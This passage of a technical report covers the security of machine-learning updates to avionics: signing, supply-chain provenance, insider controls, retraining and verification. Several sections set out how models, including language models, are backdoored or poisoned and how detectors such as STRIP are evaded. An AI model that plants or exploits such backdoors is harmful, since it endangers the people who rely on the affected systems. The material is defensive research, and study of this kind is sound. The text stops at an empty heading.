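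IOActive contacted Honeywell in May 2019, then worked on the findings with Honeywell and Boeing for about two months. The three companies agreed that the errors existed but disagreed about what an attacker could do with them.

| Question | IOActive | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Are the errors in the code? | Yes | Yes, and Honeywell also confirmed them |
| Can an attacker exploit them? | Yes, the software lacks common protections | No, Boeing could not produce a working attack and cited other protections |
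| Could the attacker reach the avionics network? | Yes, according to the network's configuration files | No, other defences prevent it |
| Could the attacker alter critical equipment? | Unknown, since its units may verify signatures | No |
| What is the evidence? | Analysis of the files, without an aircraft | Tests in laboratories and on an aircraft |

Boeing told Dark Reading that IOActive had examined only one part of the network with "rudimentary tools" and had ignored Boeing's verified results (*Boeing 787 On-Board Network Vulnerable to Remote Hacking, Researcher Says*). The FAA also disputed the findings, according to ABC7 Chicago (*Boeing 787 jet entertainment system software vulnerable to hacking, engineer says*, 2019). WIRED reports that other researchers who reviewed the work thought a full attack on the most sensitive systems was still a remote prospect, but saw the errors as a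 sign that Boeing had paid too little attention to security (*A Boeing Code Leak Exposes Security Flaws Deep in a 787's Guts*).

Tests on an aircraft are stronger evidence than an analysis of files, but Boeing did not publish the details, so outsiders cannot evaluate the tests. Boeing and IOActive may also have examined different software. Boeing said that protections added by the compiler would block some of the errors, but IOActive found no such protections in its copy. IOActive asked several times which version Boeing had tested and received no answer. In *The guy with rudimentary tools who hyped things* (2022), a post on his blog Reversemode, Santamarta writes that he signed a non-disclosure agreement to discuss the technical questions with Boeing, but that no discussion followed.

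Whichever side is right, verifying the supplier's signature in the receiving unit itself would prevent an intruder on the avionics network from installing altered weights just by starting an update.

### Harm from genuine parts

A signature check also does not stop an attacker who uses genuine parts. Version counters prevent rollback attacks, but someone who controls the delivery instructions can still send a current part to the wrong aircraft. The signed configuration store would catch a mismatch like this, for example weights meant for another helicopter variant.

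Attackers need even less access to block updates, and they have done so. Garmin, which supplies avionics and navigation databases, said an attack encrypted some of its systems on 23 July 2020, according to Plane & Pilot's *Garmin $10 Million Ransomware Attack* (2020). Four days later, AIN's *Garmin Restores Database and Flight-planning Functions* (2020) reported that database deliveries had resumed.

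The timing limited the harm. The current databases were valid from 16 July to 13 August, so operators who had already loaded them were not affected, and the next set was not due for download until 6 August. If a four-day outage had begun on 11 August instead, anyone who had not yet downloaded the next set would have had no current data when the old set expired.

The attack also raised doubts about whether the data were still correct. CAA New Zealand (2020), the country's aviation regulator, asked Garmin to confirm that corrupt data posed no risk to flights. With signed databases, operators can check for themselves whether the data changed after signing.

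Unlike a navigation database, a model has no expiry date unless the supplier sets one. If the supplier sends both the withdrawal notice for version 3 and the new weights through one server, an attacker who blocks that server keeps both from the airline. The supplier could publish a signed list of current versions every week through a separate channel, so a missing list would alert the airline. The airline might even disable the function on any aircraft that has gone 30 days without a new list. This limits how long an attacker can keep a bad model in service, but it also lets the same attacker disable the function by blocking the lists for 30 days. An airline should use this rule only for functions the aircraft can do without.

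Genuine files can also fill a unit's storage. Suppose a unit has 500 MiB and keeps two versions of the climb-and-descent networks and tables, at 223 MiB each. That leaves 54 MiB. If the unit accepted another large part and deleted the older version to make room, it would lose its fallback. Unnecessary log entries can also push out the records of an intrusion. The unit should read each part's size from its header and refuse any part that will not fit, and it should reserve fixed areas for the fallback, the recovery image and the security log.

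### People with legitimate access

Insiders already have some of the access that outsiders must gain. The taxonomy from Ben-Gurion University groups deliberate insider attacks with honest mistakes. Many controls work against both because they require a second person to confirm what the first has done.

| Person | What this person could do alone | Who or what could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's ML engineer | Alter the weights before the final tests | A colleague who repeats the training and compares the behaviour |
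| Supplier's quality manager | Sign an unapproved file | A second approver and the signing log |
| Airline's configuration engineer | Assign an outdated or unsuitable part | A reviewer and the manufacturer's list of approved combinations |
| Airline's server administrator | Delay, delete or copy parts | Logs on a system the administrator cannot change |
| Mechanic | Load the wrong part or use an unapproved loader | The receiving unit's own checks and an automatic report to the airline |

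The first check is the weakest. Two training runs rarely produce identical weights, because they usually start from different random values, so the colleague cannot rely on comparing hashes. Comparing outputs would reveal a general loss of accuracy but could miss a backdoor. The supplier can make training repeatable by fixing the random values, software versions and hardware, although this is laborious for a large model.

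None of these controls is reliable if the two people collude or if the second approves without checking. A small operator may have only one mechanic on a night shift. An automatic report from the aircraft is particularly useful there because it goes to someone at another site.

### Recorded data on the way back

Aircraft also send data to the ground, such as engine readings, fault reports and flight recordings. In 2007, Robinson and colleagues described the security of this traffic as unexplored. Someone who alters it could hide a fault from mechanics or make them look for one that does not exist. Ghazanfari and colleagues suggest encrypting the data, rejecting replayed messages, and comparing incoming data with normal values.

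If the supplier trains the next version of the weight estimator on recorded takeoffs, false recordings can change a model that the supplier will later sign and send to the whole fleet. An attacker could therefore enter the update pathway through the return path, poisoning the training data without access to any of the supplier's computers.

The aircraft can protect its recordings by signing them. The weight estimator's inputs for one takeoff occupy 1,400 bytes, and a common elliptic-curve signature adds only 64. The aircraft should also number the recordings so that gaps in the numbers reveal deletions. Otherwise, an attacker could delete every recording of a takeoff from a high-altitude airfield, and the new model would perform poorly there even though the remaining recordings were genuine.

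Training needs the correct weight for each takeoff as well as the signed flight data. The signature does not cover the weights, which have to come from another source, such as a weighing on the ground. Someone who changed the weight records could teach the model wrong answers without altering the flight data.

### Has it happened?

Aviation Week wrote that there were no recorded cases of unauthorised access to an airliner's flight controls. The Ben-Gurion taxonomy collects published attacks on aircraft, system by system. Its examples come from academic research and threats presented by industry, because attacks could not yet be attributed to particular groups. Neither source reports malicious software being loaded onto certified flight equipment.

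This is limited evidence that no such case exists. The taxonomy was based on published work, not airlines' maintenance records, and the magazine's statement covered only flight controls. An altered file might also go unnoticed in an old unit that doesn't check signatures.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) describes a virus that spread on removable drives at Creech Air Force Base in the United States in 2011. The virus recorded the keystrokes of Predator and Reaper drone pilots, so it was probably in the ground control stations rather than on board the drones. It still crossed between networks that the base had deliberately kept apart, and an infected USB stick could do the same while an update is being loaded.

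IOActive recounts that a team led by the US Department of Homeland Security remotely penetrated a parked Boeing 757 in a 2016 test. The details are classified, and Boeing said the test identified no vulnerabilities in the aircraft.

### What machine learning adds

Machine learning increases some of these exposures because models can be large. The climb-and-descent networks and tables are almost 2,000 times as large as the 120 KB program in the engine-controller test. Large files encourage airlines to replace disks with network and wireless delivery, which gives attackers more places to reach the files. Developers may also be tempted to skip integrity checks to save time, although hashing files of this size takes only a few seconds.

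More frequent updates give an attacker more opportunities. An airline with 100 aircraft already loads navigation databases about 1,300 times a year. Also loading new weights every three months would add 400 sessions a year, an increase of about 30%, and each session involves a loader and a mechanic. Reviewers may also become less careful if they have to approve a new model every few weeks.

Large models may need an accelerator, a chip specialised for neural-network calculations. Other software controls the chip through a program called a driver, which typically has more access to memory than ordinary programs. A flaw in the driver can therefore affect software that has nothing to do with the model. Careful development does not eliminate such flaws. Santamarta reported memory errors in two drivers of the Collins display, although its software is certified to level A. Hardware that restricts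 which memory the accelerator can reach would limit the damage. The weight estimator needs no accelerator because its network is small enough to run on an ordinary 300 MHz processor.

An attacker on the ground can enter through a model file, because some file formats for trained models can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. An engineer who downloads a pretrained model in such a format could infect the build system. Suppliers can avoid this by accepting only formats limited to numbers and a description of the network, but the parser for those formats still needs testing.

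### Cheaper searches for flaws

Santamarta spent many weeks analysing the Collins software with tools that help a person read machine code. In 2026, AI models can do much of this work, and can find serious flaws and write programs to exploit them with little human help. Attackers therefore need less time and expertise to study a leaked part, and suppliers can rely less on the obscurity of their code. The 2022 Ben-Gurion ratings probably underestimate what individuals and small groups can now do with software.

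AI has not made access easier to the same extent. An attacker still needs a copy of the software and a route to the equipment, and finding a flaw in one program does not give the attacker the supplier's private key. Testing an attack on real avionics also remains expensive.

Suppliers can use the same AI tools to find flaws, but correcting those flaws in certified equipment takes much longer. IOActive and Collins began discussing the display's flaws in March 2021. In April 2022, Collins was still planning to start developing the corrected release that year, and it would then have to verify and certify the changes for several configurations and platforms. Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to search their loading and verification code with these tools before certification, when corrections cost less.

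## What can a valid signature not show about a model?

A valid signature on version 4 of the helicopter estimator's weights shows that the supplier approved this file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show how the weights were produced or how the estimator behaves. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide by engineers from Google, NVIDIA and other companies, states that a signature does not by itself guarantee a model's performance or robustness, because these depend on the training process and the data.

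Suppose that someone plants a backdoor in the estimator during training. The model then passes every check between the supplier and the flight:

1. The training program writes the weights to a file. A backdoor that someone edits in later leaves a clean original for comparison, but here no clean version ever existed.
2. Engineers test the model. The trigger is not in the test data, so the average error and R² meet their targets.
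3. The supplier calculates the manifest's hashes from this file, and the quality manager signs.
4. The airline, the data loader and the aircraft computer verify the signature, which is genuine.
5. At each start, the computer finds that the weights match the manifest, and attestation reports the approved model.
6. During the flight, repeated checks confirm that no bit has flipped, including the bits that make up the backdoor.

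### How a model goes wrong before anyone signs it

Someone who can add or alter the recorded takeoffs or their weights may train the weight estimator to associate a rare input pattern with a light helicopter. The training procedure works correctly and fits the false records along with the genuine ones.

A model can also inherit a backdoor from a pretrained network. Developers of camera systems often start with a network that another organisation trained on general images, then continue training it on their own images. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, *Artificial intelligence*, calls tampering with such pretrained components "model poisoning" and sets out separate measures for it and for data poisoning. It also calls for tests of resistance to poisoning, but does not guarantee protection against all attacks.

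The tools can also activate a backdoor hidden in a model, even if nobody has tampered with them. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes six image classifiers that ignored a trigger until an ordinary, unmodified compiler converted them. Compilers reorder arithmetic to save time, which changes a model's outputs by less than a millionth. The researchers designed their models to magnify this difference when the trigger was present. After any of three compilers converted the models, the trigger always worked, and the answers to ordinary inputs did not change. Four backdoor detectors did not flag the unconverted models.

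An error budget for conversion would not reveal this attack, because the two versions barely differ on ordinary inputs. The developers of the weight estimator are better protected because they require the outputs to match bit for bit. If the converted model performs the same operations in the same order with the same rounding, an attacker has no numerical difference to magnify.

A signature on a converted model file identifies its publisher but does not prove that the file is faithful to the original. Rebuilding the file can prove that, but outside aviation, few publishers record enough to let anyone do so. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 popular language models that publishers had converted to a compact number format. None came with a record of the build environment, so nobody could rebuild the files from recorded inputs alone. For four of the models,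 Liu and Tsai supplied a missing compiler setting and, where necessary, the conversion recipe. Rebuilding then produced identical files in seven of eight cases on one type of processor. If the original model contains a backdoor, however, a faithful conversion reproduces it.

### How little poisoned data is enough

A few false records can corrupt a model even among many genuine ones. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The attack's success depended on how many documents were poisoned rather than their share of the training data. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest,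 and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

The group found the same pattern when it fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Further training on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly, so it may be a poor way to clean a pretrained network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and that 250 documents may not be enough to teach a large model a complex one.

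Small networks can hold backdoors too. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) added a small square to 600 of 50,000 training images of handwritten digits and labelled those 600 as 7. The trained network, with only 80,758 parameters, classified 99.86% of test digits bearing the square as 7. It classified 98.86% of normal digits correctly, slightly more than a clean network.

In some cases a single record is enough. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved this for linear models and simple neural networks in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. The easiest case to follow is a model with an input that never varies in genuine data:

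estimate = v·a + w·s

Suppose that s is 0 in every genuine recording. The genuine data then don't constrain w, and training normally leaves it at 0. Adding one false recording with a = 0, s = 1 and a high weight raises w without changing v. Every test on genuine data still gives the same result, but anyone who can set s to 1 on the aircraft can raise the estimate.

An engineer could find and remove a constant input, but a constant combination of inputs is harder to spot. For example, the weight estimator reads each of its 14 parameters at 25 moments, and altitude never jumps up and down every half second in a real takeoff. Each reading in such a zigzag could be within its permitted range, so the supplier should also check how readings change over time. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether data checks would catch their false record. Their attacker doesn't need to see the training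 data, but must know the training method and the data's size and range.

The experiments differ from the weight estimator in important ways:

| Model | Poisoned data | Main difference from the weight estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, up to 13 billion parameters | 250 documents | Vastly larger, and trained on text that strangers can publish |
| Digit classifier, 80,758 parameters | 600 of 50,000 images | Chooses between ten classes |
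| Forecasts of traffic, weather and electrical equipment | 3% of time steps in 30% of the variables | Predicts future values of its own inputs |
| Linear models and simple networks | One record | The proof may require a record with extreme values |

None of these numbers is a safe limit for avionics. In particular, we can infer little from the 250 documents about a network that learns from a few thousand takeoffs. But in avionics too, neither a low percentage of false records nor a small network is reassuring.

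An attacker must also be able to produce the trigger in flight. For a camera that guides landings, the trigger might be a pattern painted beside the runway. For the weight estimator, it would be a particular sequence of speeds, altitudes and engine powers, which only the pilot or someone who controls the sensors could produce on purpose. However, a trigger that resembles a rare manoeuvre could occur by chance.

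### Tests for backdoors and how they fail

The best-known test is STRIP, which Gao and colleagues designed to detect images that contain a trigger. It blends the incoming image with up to 100 others, one at a time, and records the model's answers. A normal 8 blended with other digits produces many different answers. If the 8 contains a trigger for 7, the model answers 7 almost every time. STRIP measures the variation by the entropy of the probabilities y that the model assigns to the classes:

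H = −Σ y · log₂ y

H is 0 if the model assigns all probability to one class and 1 if it splits the probability evenly between two. STRIP averages H over all the blends and flags the image if the average falls below a threshold. With a threshold that wrongly rejected 1% of clean images, STRIP caught every triggered image in four of five experiments and missed 1.85% in the other.

STRIP can't rule out a backdoor before a model enters service, because it examines inputs, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered image to give it. In service, a false-alarm rate of one image in 100 would be far too high for a camera that takes several pictures a second.

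Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP may miss triggers that work only on certain classes. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (*Live Trojan Attacks*, 2020) describes a model that attackers trained to give normal entropy on triggered images. This lowered the trigger's success rate only from 99.97% to 95.16%. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), the backdoor is in the network's structure, and STRIP flagged none of the 20 triggered images.

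The weight estimator has no classes, so STRIP would need a different measure of variation. *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted STRIP and 12 other defences to networks that forecast sensor readings, the tested networks most similar to the estimator. On a detection scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, STRIP scored between 0.30 and 0.52.

Several of the other defences failed because the attacks changed only some of the variables, and the many clean ones hid the damage. Other defences look for examples that a network learns unusually fast. This method works for classifiers, but the forecasting networks soon fitted poisoned and clean data equally well. Retraining on data known to be clean helped somewhat.

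Nguyen and colleagues' own method assesses each variable separately and trains mainly on those that look reliable. They tested it against *BACKTIME* (2024), an early attack on forecasts with several variables. On road traffic data, the defence increased the average gap between the triggered forecast and the attacker's target from 14.2 to 39.3, while the best earlier defence reached 22.4. The error on clean data rose only from 17.6 to 18.0. However, *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) reports a newer attack that targets chosen future moments much more accurately than BACKTIME.

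### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better tests will not solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the paper, an attacker trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key, which lets the attacker slightly change any input to reverse the model's answer.

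If the tester can only run the model, the result applies to any classifier. The attacker adds a calculation that treats one part of the input as a message and another as its digital signature, and reverses the answer if the signature is valid. Without the attacker's key, finding an input that triggers the reversal is as hard as forging a signature on a software part. The proof assumes only that secure signatures are possible. This method is not designed to hide the added calculation from someone who can read the network, so an inspector who compared the weight estimator with its approved description should notice the extra layers.

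A stronger result covers testers who have the weights, the structure and the training data, but it applies to far fewer models. These have one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. One type calculates:

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Training sets only the wᵢ. The attacker chooses gᵢ that look random but are built so that adding a secret vector k to any input x shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of every term, and so of the answer. To distinguish these gᵢ from truly random numbers, a tester would have to solve a lattice problem of the kind that protects post-quantum cryptography. The attacker can follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

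This proof does not cover the weight estimator, because training adjusts all of the estimator's layers and its output is a number rather than a yes or no. The paper calls the result a proof of concept and leaves open whether it extends to other training methods. The result still means that a clean test result can't, in general, prove that a model has no backdoor.

The paper also considers how to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. One idea is to add random noise to the input and average the answers, which works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an attacker can corrupt all the inputs around a chosen one, so that averaging over them doesn't help. They propose asking the model about random inputs farther away. If the correct answer is a linear function f without a constant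 term, then for any r:

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The computer chooses a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. A backdoor that affects few inputs will probably affect neither run. If the model is wrong for one input in 100, at least 98% of such pairs give the right answer, and the median result from several pairs is almost always right. The published method chooses the random inputs so that each looks like an ordinary input.

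The group has proofs for functions that are nearly linear or polynomial and for one other class of simple functions. The relationship between a helicopter's weight and 350 readings may not be that simple. If it were, the supplier might be better off with a short formula that engineers could inspect.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that attackers who can only poison labels cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. The backdoor works only if the model learned the trigger rule from labelled examples, so a defender with the weights and equally many examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. But the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, and an airline might have none until after an incident. The proof also does not cover attackers who tamper with the random numbers or write the weights directly.

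### What records of a model's origin add

Since tests can miss a backdoor, the supplier also needs provenance records, which document where a model came from and what happened to it. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes between signed claims that a file is unchanged, claims that a certain process produced it from certain inputs, and claims that it has a certain property, such as a test score. It recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between training and release.

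| Record | Question it answers | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signed dataset | Did training use the recordings that the data team approved? | Someone falsified them before the team signed |
| Build record | Which computer, tools, settings and inputs produced the file? | One of the inputs may contain a backdoor |
| Component inventory | Which pretrained networks and libraries did the supplier use? | A listed component may have an undiscovered flaw |
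| Repeated training | Do the recorded data and settings produce these weights? | Poisoned data produce the same backdoor again |

Build records often follow SLSA, a framework for software supply chains. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), these records contain the builder's identity, the build instructions, parameters and environment, and hashes of the components. SLSA does not cover the file's route after the build, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), so the airline still needs the distribution checks.

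In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a signature format for models, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). A separate signature file lists the hash of every file in a set, which may include weights, settings and datasets, and one signature covers the whole list. Suppliers can use their existing certificates or the Sigstore service, which issues short-lived certificates and logs each signature publicly. NVIDIA has signed every model in its catalogue this way since March 2025.

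OMS does much the same job as the signed manifest for the weight estimator. Aircraft loaders are designed for aviation's own signature formats, so OMS would be most useful within the supplier, between the training team and the team that builds the loadable part. The signature should cover everything that affects the output. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded through unsigned templates and other files even though the weights were signed. Signing the full set and checking it at the time of use would have prevented the attack.

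Records of training itself are less mature. *Sentry* (2025) proposes authenticating datasets as well as models, but when OMS appeared, its developers were still planning to add details such as the hardware and the sources of the training data.

### Why training is hard to repeat

The strongest check on a build record is for a second team to repeat the training and get the same hash. The team can reproduce the random starting weights and the random order of the examples if it has the seed, the number from which the computer generated them.

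Rounding is harder to control. A graphics card splits a long sum among thousands of small processors and may add their results in whatever order they finish. A different order can change the last digit of the sum, and each training step starts from the previous step's result. If a difference of one part in ten million doubled every 100 steps, it would be as large as the weights after about 2,300 steps. New library versions and different hardware can also change the order.

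For a network as small as the weight estimator, the supplier could avoid this by training on a single processor core with fixed software, which is slow but probably practical. The supplier and an independent reviewer could also choose the seed together. Each would pick a secret number and send the other its hash, then both would reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither could control the result, which would prevent the tampering with random numbers in the 2022 proof.

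### A remote threat or the weakest point?

There are good reasons to consider poisoning a remote threat in aviation. The supplier can train a small network from scratch on recordings from known aircraft, not on internet text or images. It can compare a few thousand takeoffs with loading records and investigate any that don't match. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) found no reports of poisoning incidents in the press or in earlier research on autonomous vehicles.

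If someone alters the training records before the data team signs them, no later signature or hash check will reveal it, and the resulting model goes to the whole fleet. By contrast, the loader, the aircraft computer and the configuration store can each detect weights that were altered in the airline's library. Avionics also involve many companies, and *Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature* (2024) names their inconsistent security practices as one way for attackers to gain access to components.

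Which view is right depends on the model. An outsider would struggle to poison the weight estimator and then produce the trigger, so insiders and honest mistakes in the weight records are more realistic concerns. Anyone near the runway could show a trigger to a landing camera, so a camera whose developers started with a downloaded network or bought images from contractors is much more exposed, and training may well be its weakest point.

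In either case, a simple check that does not rely on the model can limit the harm. Suppose a helicopter weighs 2,000 kg empty and carries 500 kg of fuel and two pilots who together weigh 170 kg. It must weigh at least 2,670 kg, so the computer can reject any lower estimate. If the true weight is 3,600 kg, a backdoor could make the estimate 1,600 kg too low without the check, but at most 930 kg too low with it. An error of 930 kg is still dangerous, but the check limits the error even if nobody has found the backdoor.

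## What happens when a model is retrained, or an update has to be withdrawn?

Suppose an operator in the mountains compares version 3 of the helicopter weight estimator with its loading records and finds the estimates too low at high altitude. The supplier has to retrain the neural network because no single parameter is at fault, whereas a programmer could correct ordinary software by rewriting the faulty line. Retraining changes the design of an approved part, even if the new file has the same size and structure as the old one.

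### From a finding in service to an installed part

The supplier's engineers first look for simpler causes, such as an outdated file, a wrong scaling bound or a faulty sensor. If the model itself is wrong, the operator may have to switch the function off until a new version arrives. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes drift monitoring, which compares the inputs and outputs seen in service with those from training and can reveal a gradual change before anyone notices bad results. It also reports six interviews with engineers and researchers, who stressed how little oversight exists once a model is in service.

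Next, the supplier collects takeoffs from high airfields, with the true weight for each, and sets some aside for testing before training begins. Valot and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,811 test takeoffs to estimate the average error to within 5% of its value, at 99% confidence, and they had 2,110. This margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of takeoffs. With 60 test takeoffs from high airfields, the supplier would know the average error there only to within about 27%, assuming that errors there have a similar size and spread. The takeoffs that exposed the fault are valuable for training, but the supplier can't then use them as an independent test.

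After a model is retrained and verified, someone has to classify the change as minor or major. Aviation authorities treat a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness. An approved design organisation can usually release a minor change under its own procedures, while a major change needs closer involvement from the authority. The number of altered bytes is a poor guide to the classification, because the effect on airworthiness depends on how the model's output is used. Slightly better weights may well be a minor change if the output only helps engineers plan the replacement of mechanical parts, but the change is much harder to call minor if the output feeds a terrain-warning system and the new weights alter when the warning sounds.

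Once the change is approved, the supplier gives the weights a new part number, issues a matching manifest, and signs the weights and the manifest. The airline then assigns the weights to specific helicopters, usually a few at first.

### Why a small change can show up anywhere

A programmer who adds a special rule for altitudes above 3,000 metres can show that lower takeoffs still follow the old path through the code. Almost every input to a neural network passes through the same arithmetic with the same weights. Consider a model with a single weight w and one input, engine power, scaled to between 0 and 1:

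estimate = w × max(0, power − 0.2)

With w = 1, a high-altitude takeoff at a power of 0.9 gives 0.70, but the correct value is 0.735. Training corrects this by raising w to 1.05. The same change raises the estimate for a sea-level takeoff at a power of 0.6 from 0.40, which was correct, to 0.42. For a helicopter whose scale runs from 2,000 to 4,000 kg, that is an error of 40 kg.

Training adjusts the many weights of a real network to improve its output on the examples it handles badly without making it worse on those it handles well. However, training uses only the examples it has, and the output can rise or fall between them. The estimator also reuses its weights at each of the 25 moments of a takeoff. If a difference introduced at the first moment grew by 10% at each later one, it would be almost ten times as large at the end.

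The average error can hide such damage. Suppose that version 4 reduces the error by 0.3 percentage points on 1,900 of the 2,110 test takeoffs and increases it by 0.7 points on the other 210. The average error falls from 1.9% to 1.7%, even though the error has grown on one takeoff in ten. If those 210 takeoffs are all from hot, low-lying airfields, the supplier has shifted the fault to those conditions. Engineers should therefore compare the two versions takeoff by takeoff and investigate the cases where the new one does worse.

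### What the supplier can reuse

Valot and colleagues keep the weights in a parameter data item, and they claim that retraining therefore leaves the evidence for the code unchanged. Their design gives good reason to believe this.

An overflow analysis that relies only on the permitted magnitudes of the weights remains valid after retraining, provided the new weights stay within the limit. An analysis that used the actual weights has to be run again. All inputs lie between 0 and 1, so if the absolute values of the weights in a sum add up to at most 12, the sum must lie between −12 and 12. A storage format that holds values up to 16 is then safe for every set of weights within the limit. To check the ranges, the team used interval bound propagation, which passes the whole range of each input through the network and calculates the range of every intermediate result.

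The timing evidence should also remain valid, because new weights should not change how long the calculation takes. The loops have a fixed length, and the code does about the same work whether or not a value reaches one of the clamp's limits.

The claim is weaker where the build joins weights and code. In the published design, the linker, the tool that assembles the finished program, inserts the weights. Unless the supplier keeps them in a separately loadable file, new weights produce a new executable with a new hash. The engineers would then have to show that nothing outside the weights' area had changed. If the compiler has access to the weights' values, it may simplify a multiplication by 0 or 1, in which case the instructions will also differ. In the 16-bit integer version, larger weights may need a different scale factor, which could be part of the code.

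| Evidence | After retraining with the same architecture |
|---|---|
| Reviews and tests of the inference code | Reuse, if the executable code is identical and the weights stay within their limits |
| Overflow analysis | Reuse, if it covers every permitted set of weights |
| Execution time | Reuse, on the same processor with the same compiler settings |
| Dimensions, magnitudes and checksum of the weights | Redo |
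| Bit-for-bit comparison with the trained model | Redo |
| Accuracy and confidence limits | Redo, with test data that played no part in the retraining |
| Numerical stability | Redo, because it depends on the weights |
| Domain limits and thresholds of the monitor | Review, and change if the model now performs differently near the limits |
| Effect on the systems that use the estimate | Review |

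Numerical stability here means that the smallest possible step in the inputs must change the output by less than 0.001. Even error-free code can fail this test with some sets of weights.

The claim therefore holds for the code under certain conditions, but it does not cover the evidence that the model estimates weight correctly. Retraining puts that evidence in doubt.

### Verifying the changed network faster

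Tests cover a finite number of inputs. A complete verifier is a program that either proves a property for every input in a region or finds an input that violates it. For example, it might prove that a collision-avoidance network never reports a clear path when another aircraft is close ahead. Such proofs take a lot of computing, and until recently a verifier had to start again after every change to the weights.

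*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduced IVAN, a tool that reuses the earlier proof. It works on networks whose nodes act as switches, each outputting 0 if its input is negative and otherwise passing the input on. If the position of every switch were fixed, the network would reduce to a simple linear formula. But the 300 nodes in one of the turn-advice networks described earlier have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of positions, about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

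Verifiers avoid most of these by a method called branch and bound:

1. Calculate a cautious lower limit on the output for all combinations at once.
2. If this limit is good enough, the property holds and the proof is finished.
3. If not, choose one switch, split the problem into its "on" and "off" cases, and calculate a limit for each.
4. Keep splitting the unsolved cases until every case is proved or a real violation turns up.

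IVAN saves the tree of cases from the old network's proof and starts the new proof from that tree's final cases, because a slightly changed network usually needs mostly the same splits. It also drops splits that helped little in the old proof. In the paper's small example, with four switches, a fresh proof for the updated network takes nine limit calculations. Reusing the old tree reduces this to five, and pruning it as well reduces it to three.

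On harder problems, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS-XU, a set of collision-avoidance networks for drones. In the best single case, it was 43 times as fast. The verifier still has to prove every case for the new weights, so the shortcut does not weaken the result.

In 2024, members of the same team extended the idea to randomised smoothing, which gives statistical guarantees for networks too large for complete proofs. Olive, a 2025 tool from another group, extends it by first examining the cases most likely to contain a violation, which helps most when the update has introduced one.

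These methods have limits in avionics. IVAN needs the old and new networks to have the same architecture, and it saves the most time when the weights have changed little. A supplier that retrains from fresh random values gets unrelated weights, so the old proof may be of little help. Ugare and colleagues tested fully connected and convolutional networks, but the weight estimator also multiplies varying quantities together, which the switch-splitting method does not cover. It is also hard to state a useful property for the estimator, because nobody can specify the right weight for each input. Finally, cutting a proof from 38 hours to 10 makes little difference when collecting takeoff data and obtaining approval take months.

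### Why the model does not learn in flight

An aircraft could not correct its own weight estimator, even if the rules allowed it, because nothing on board supplies the true weight. Other models could learn on board. For example, a model that predicts fuel flow could compare each prediction with the measured value.

Present guidance excludes models that keep learning in service because an approval applies to a fixed design. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* explains that, under the American approach, an authority could not qualify each new generation of a changing model and would have to qualify the learning mechanism instead. That means showing in advance that no sequence of flights can teach the model something dangerous, which is far harder to support than a claim about a single set of weights.

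Learning in flight would also undermine most of the protections on board. If 100 aircraft each updated their model after each of four daily flights, the fleet would produce 400 new sets of weights a day, and none would match the hash in the signed configuration store. The equipment would have to allow weights to be changed in flight, which the ground-only interlock prevents. Two redundant computers with slightly different sensor readings would gradually learn different weights. An attacker who could influence the sensors could poison the model without tampering with a file.

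It might still be possible to verify a model that learns on the aircraft. If each update followed a fixed calculation and the aircraft kept signed recordings of its inputs, a ground computer could repeat the updates and work out what the model's hash should be. A match would show that the model had learned as designed, but not that the updated model works well.

A compromise is to retrain models on the ground using service data and release frozen versions more often. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* discusses a 2025 framework by Christensen and others that does this in rapid cycles. They acknowledge that the framework conflicts with the usual certification practice of fixing requirements in advance, and that aircraft hardware cannot change as often as software.

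### The A320 withdrawal of November 2025

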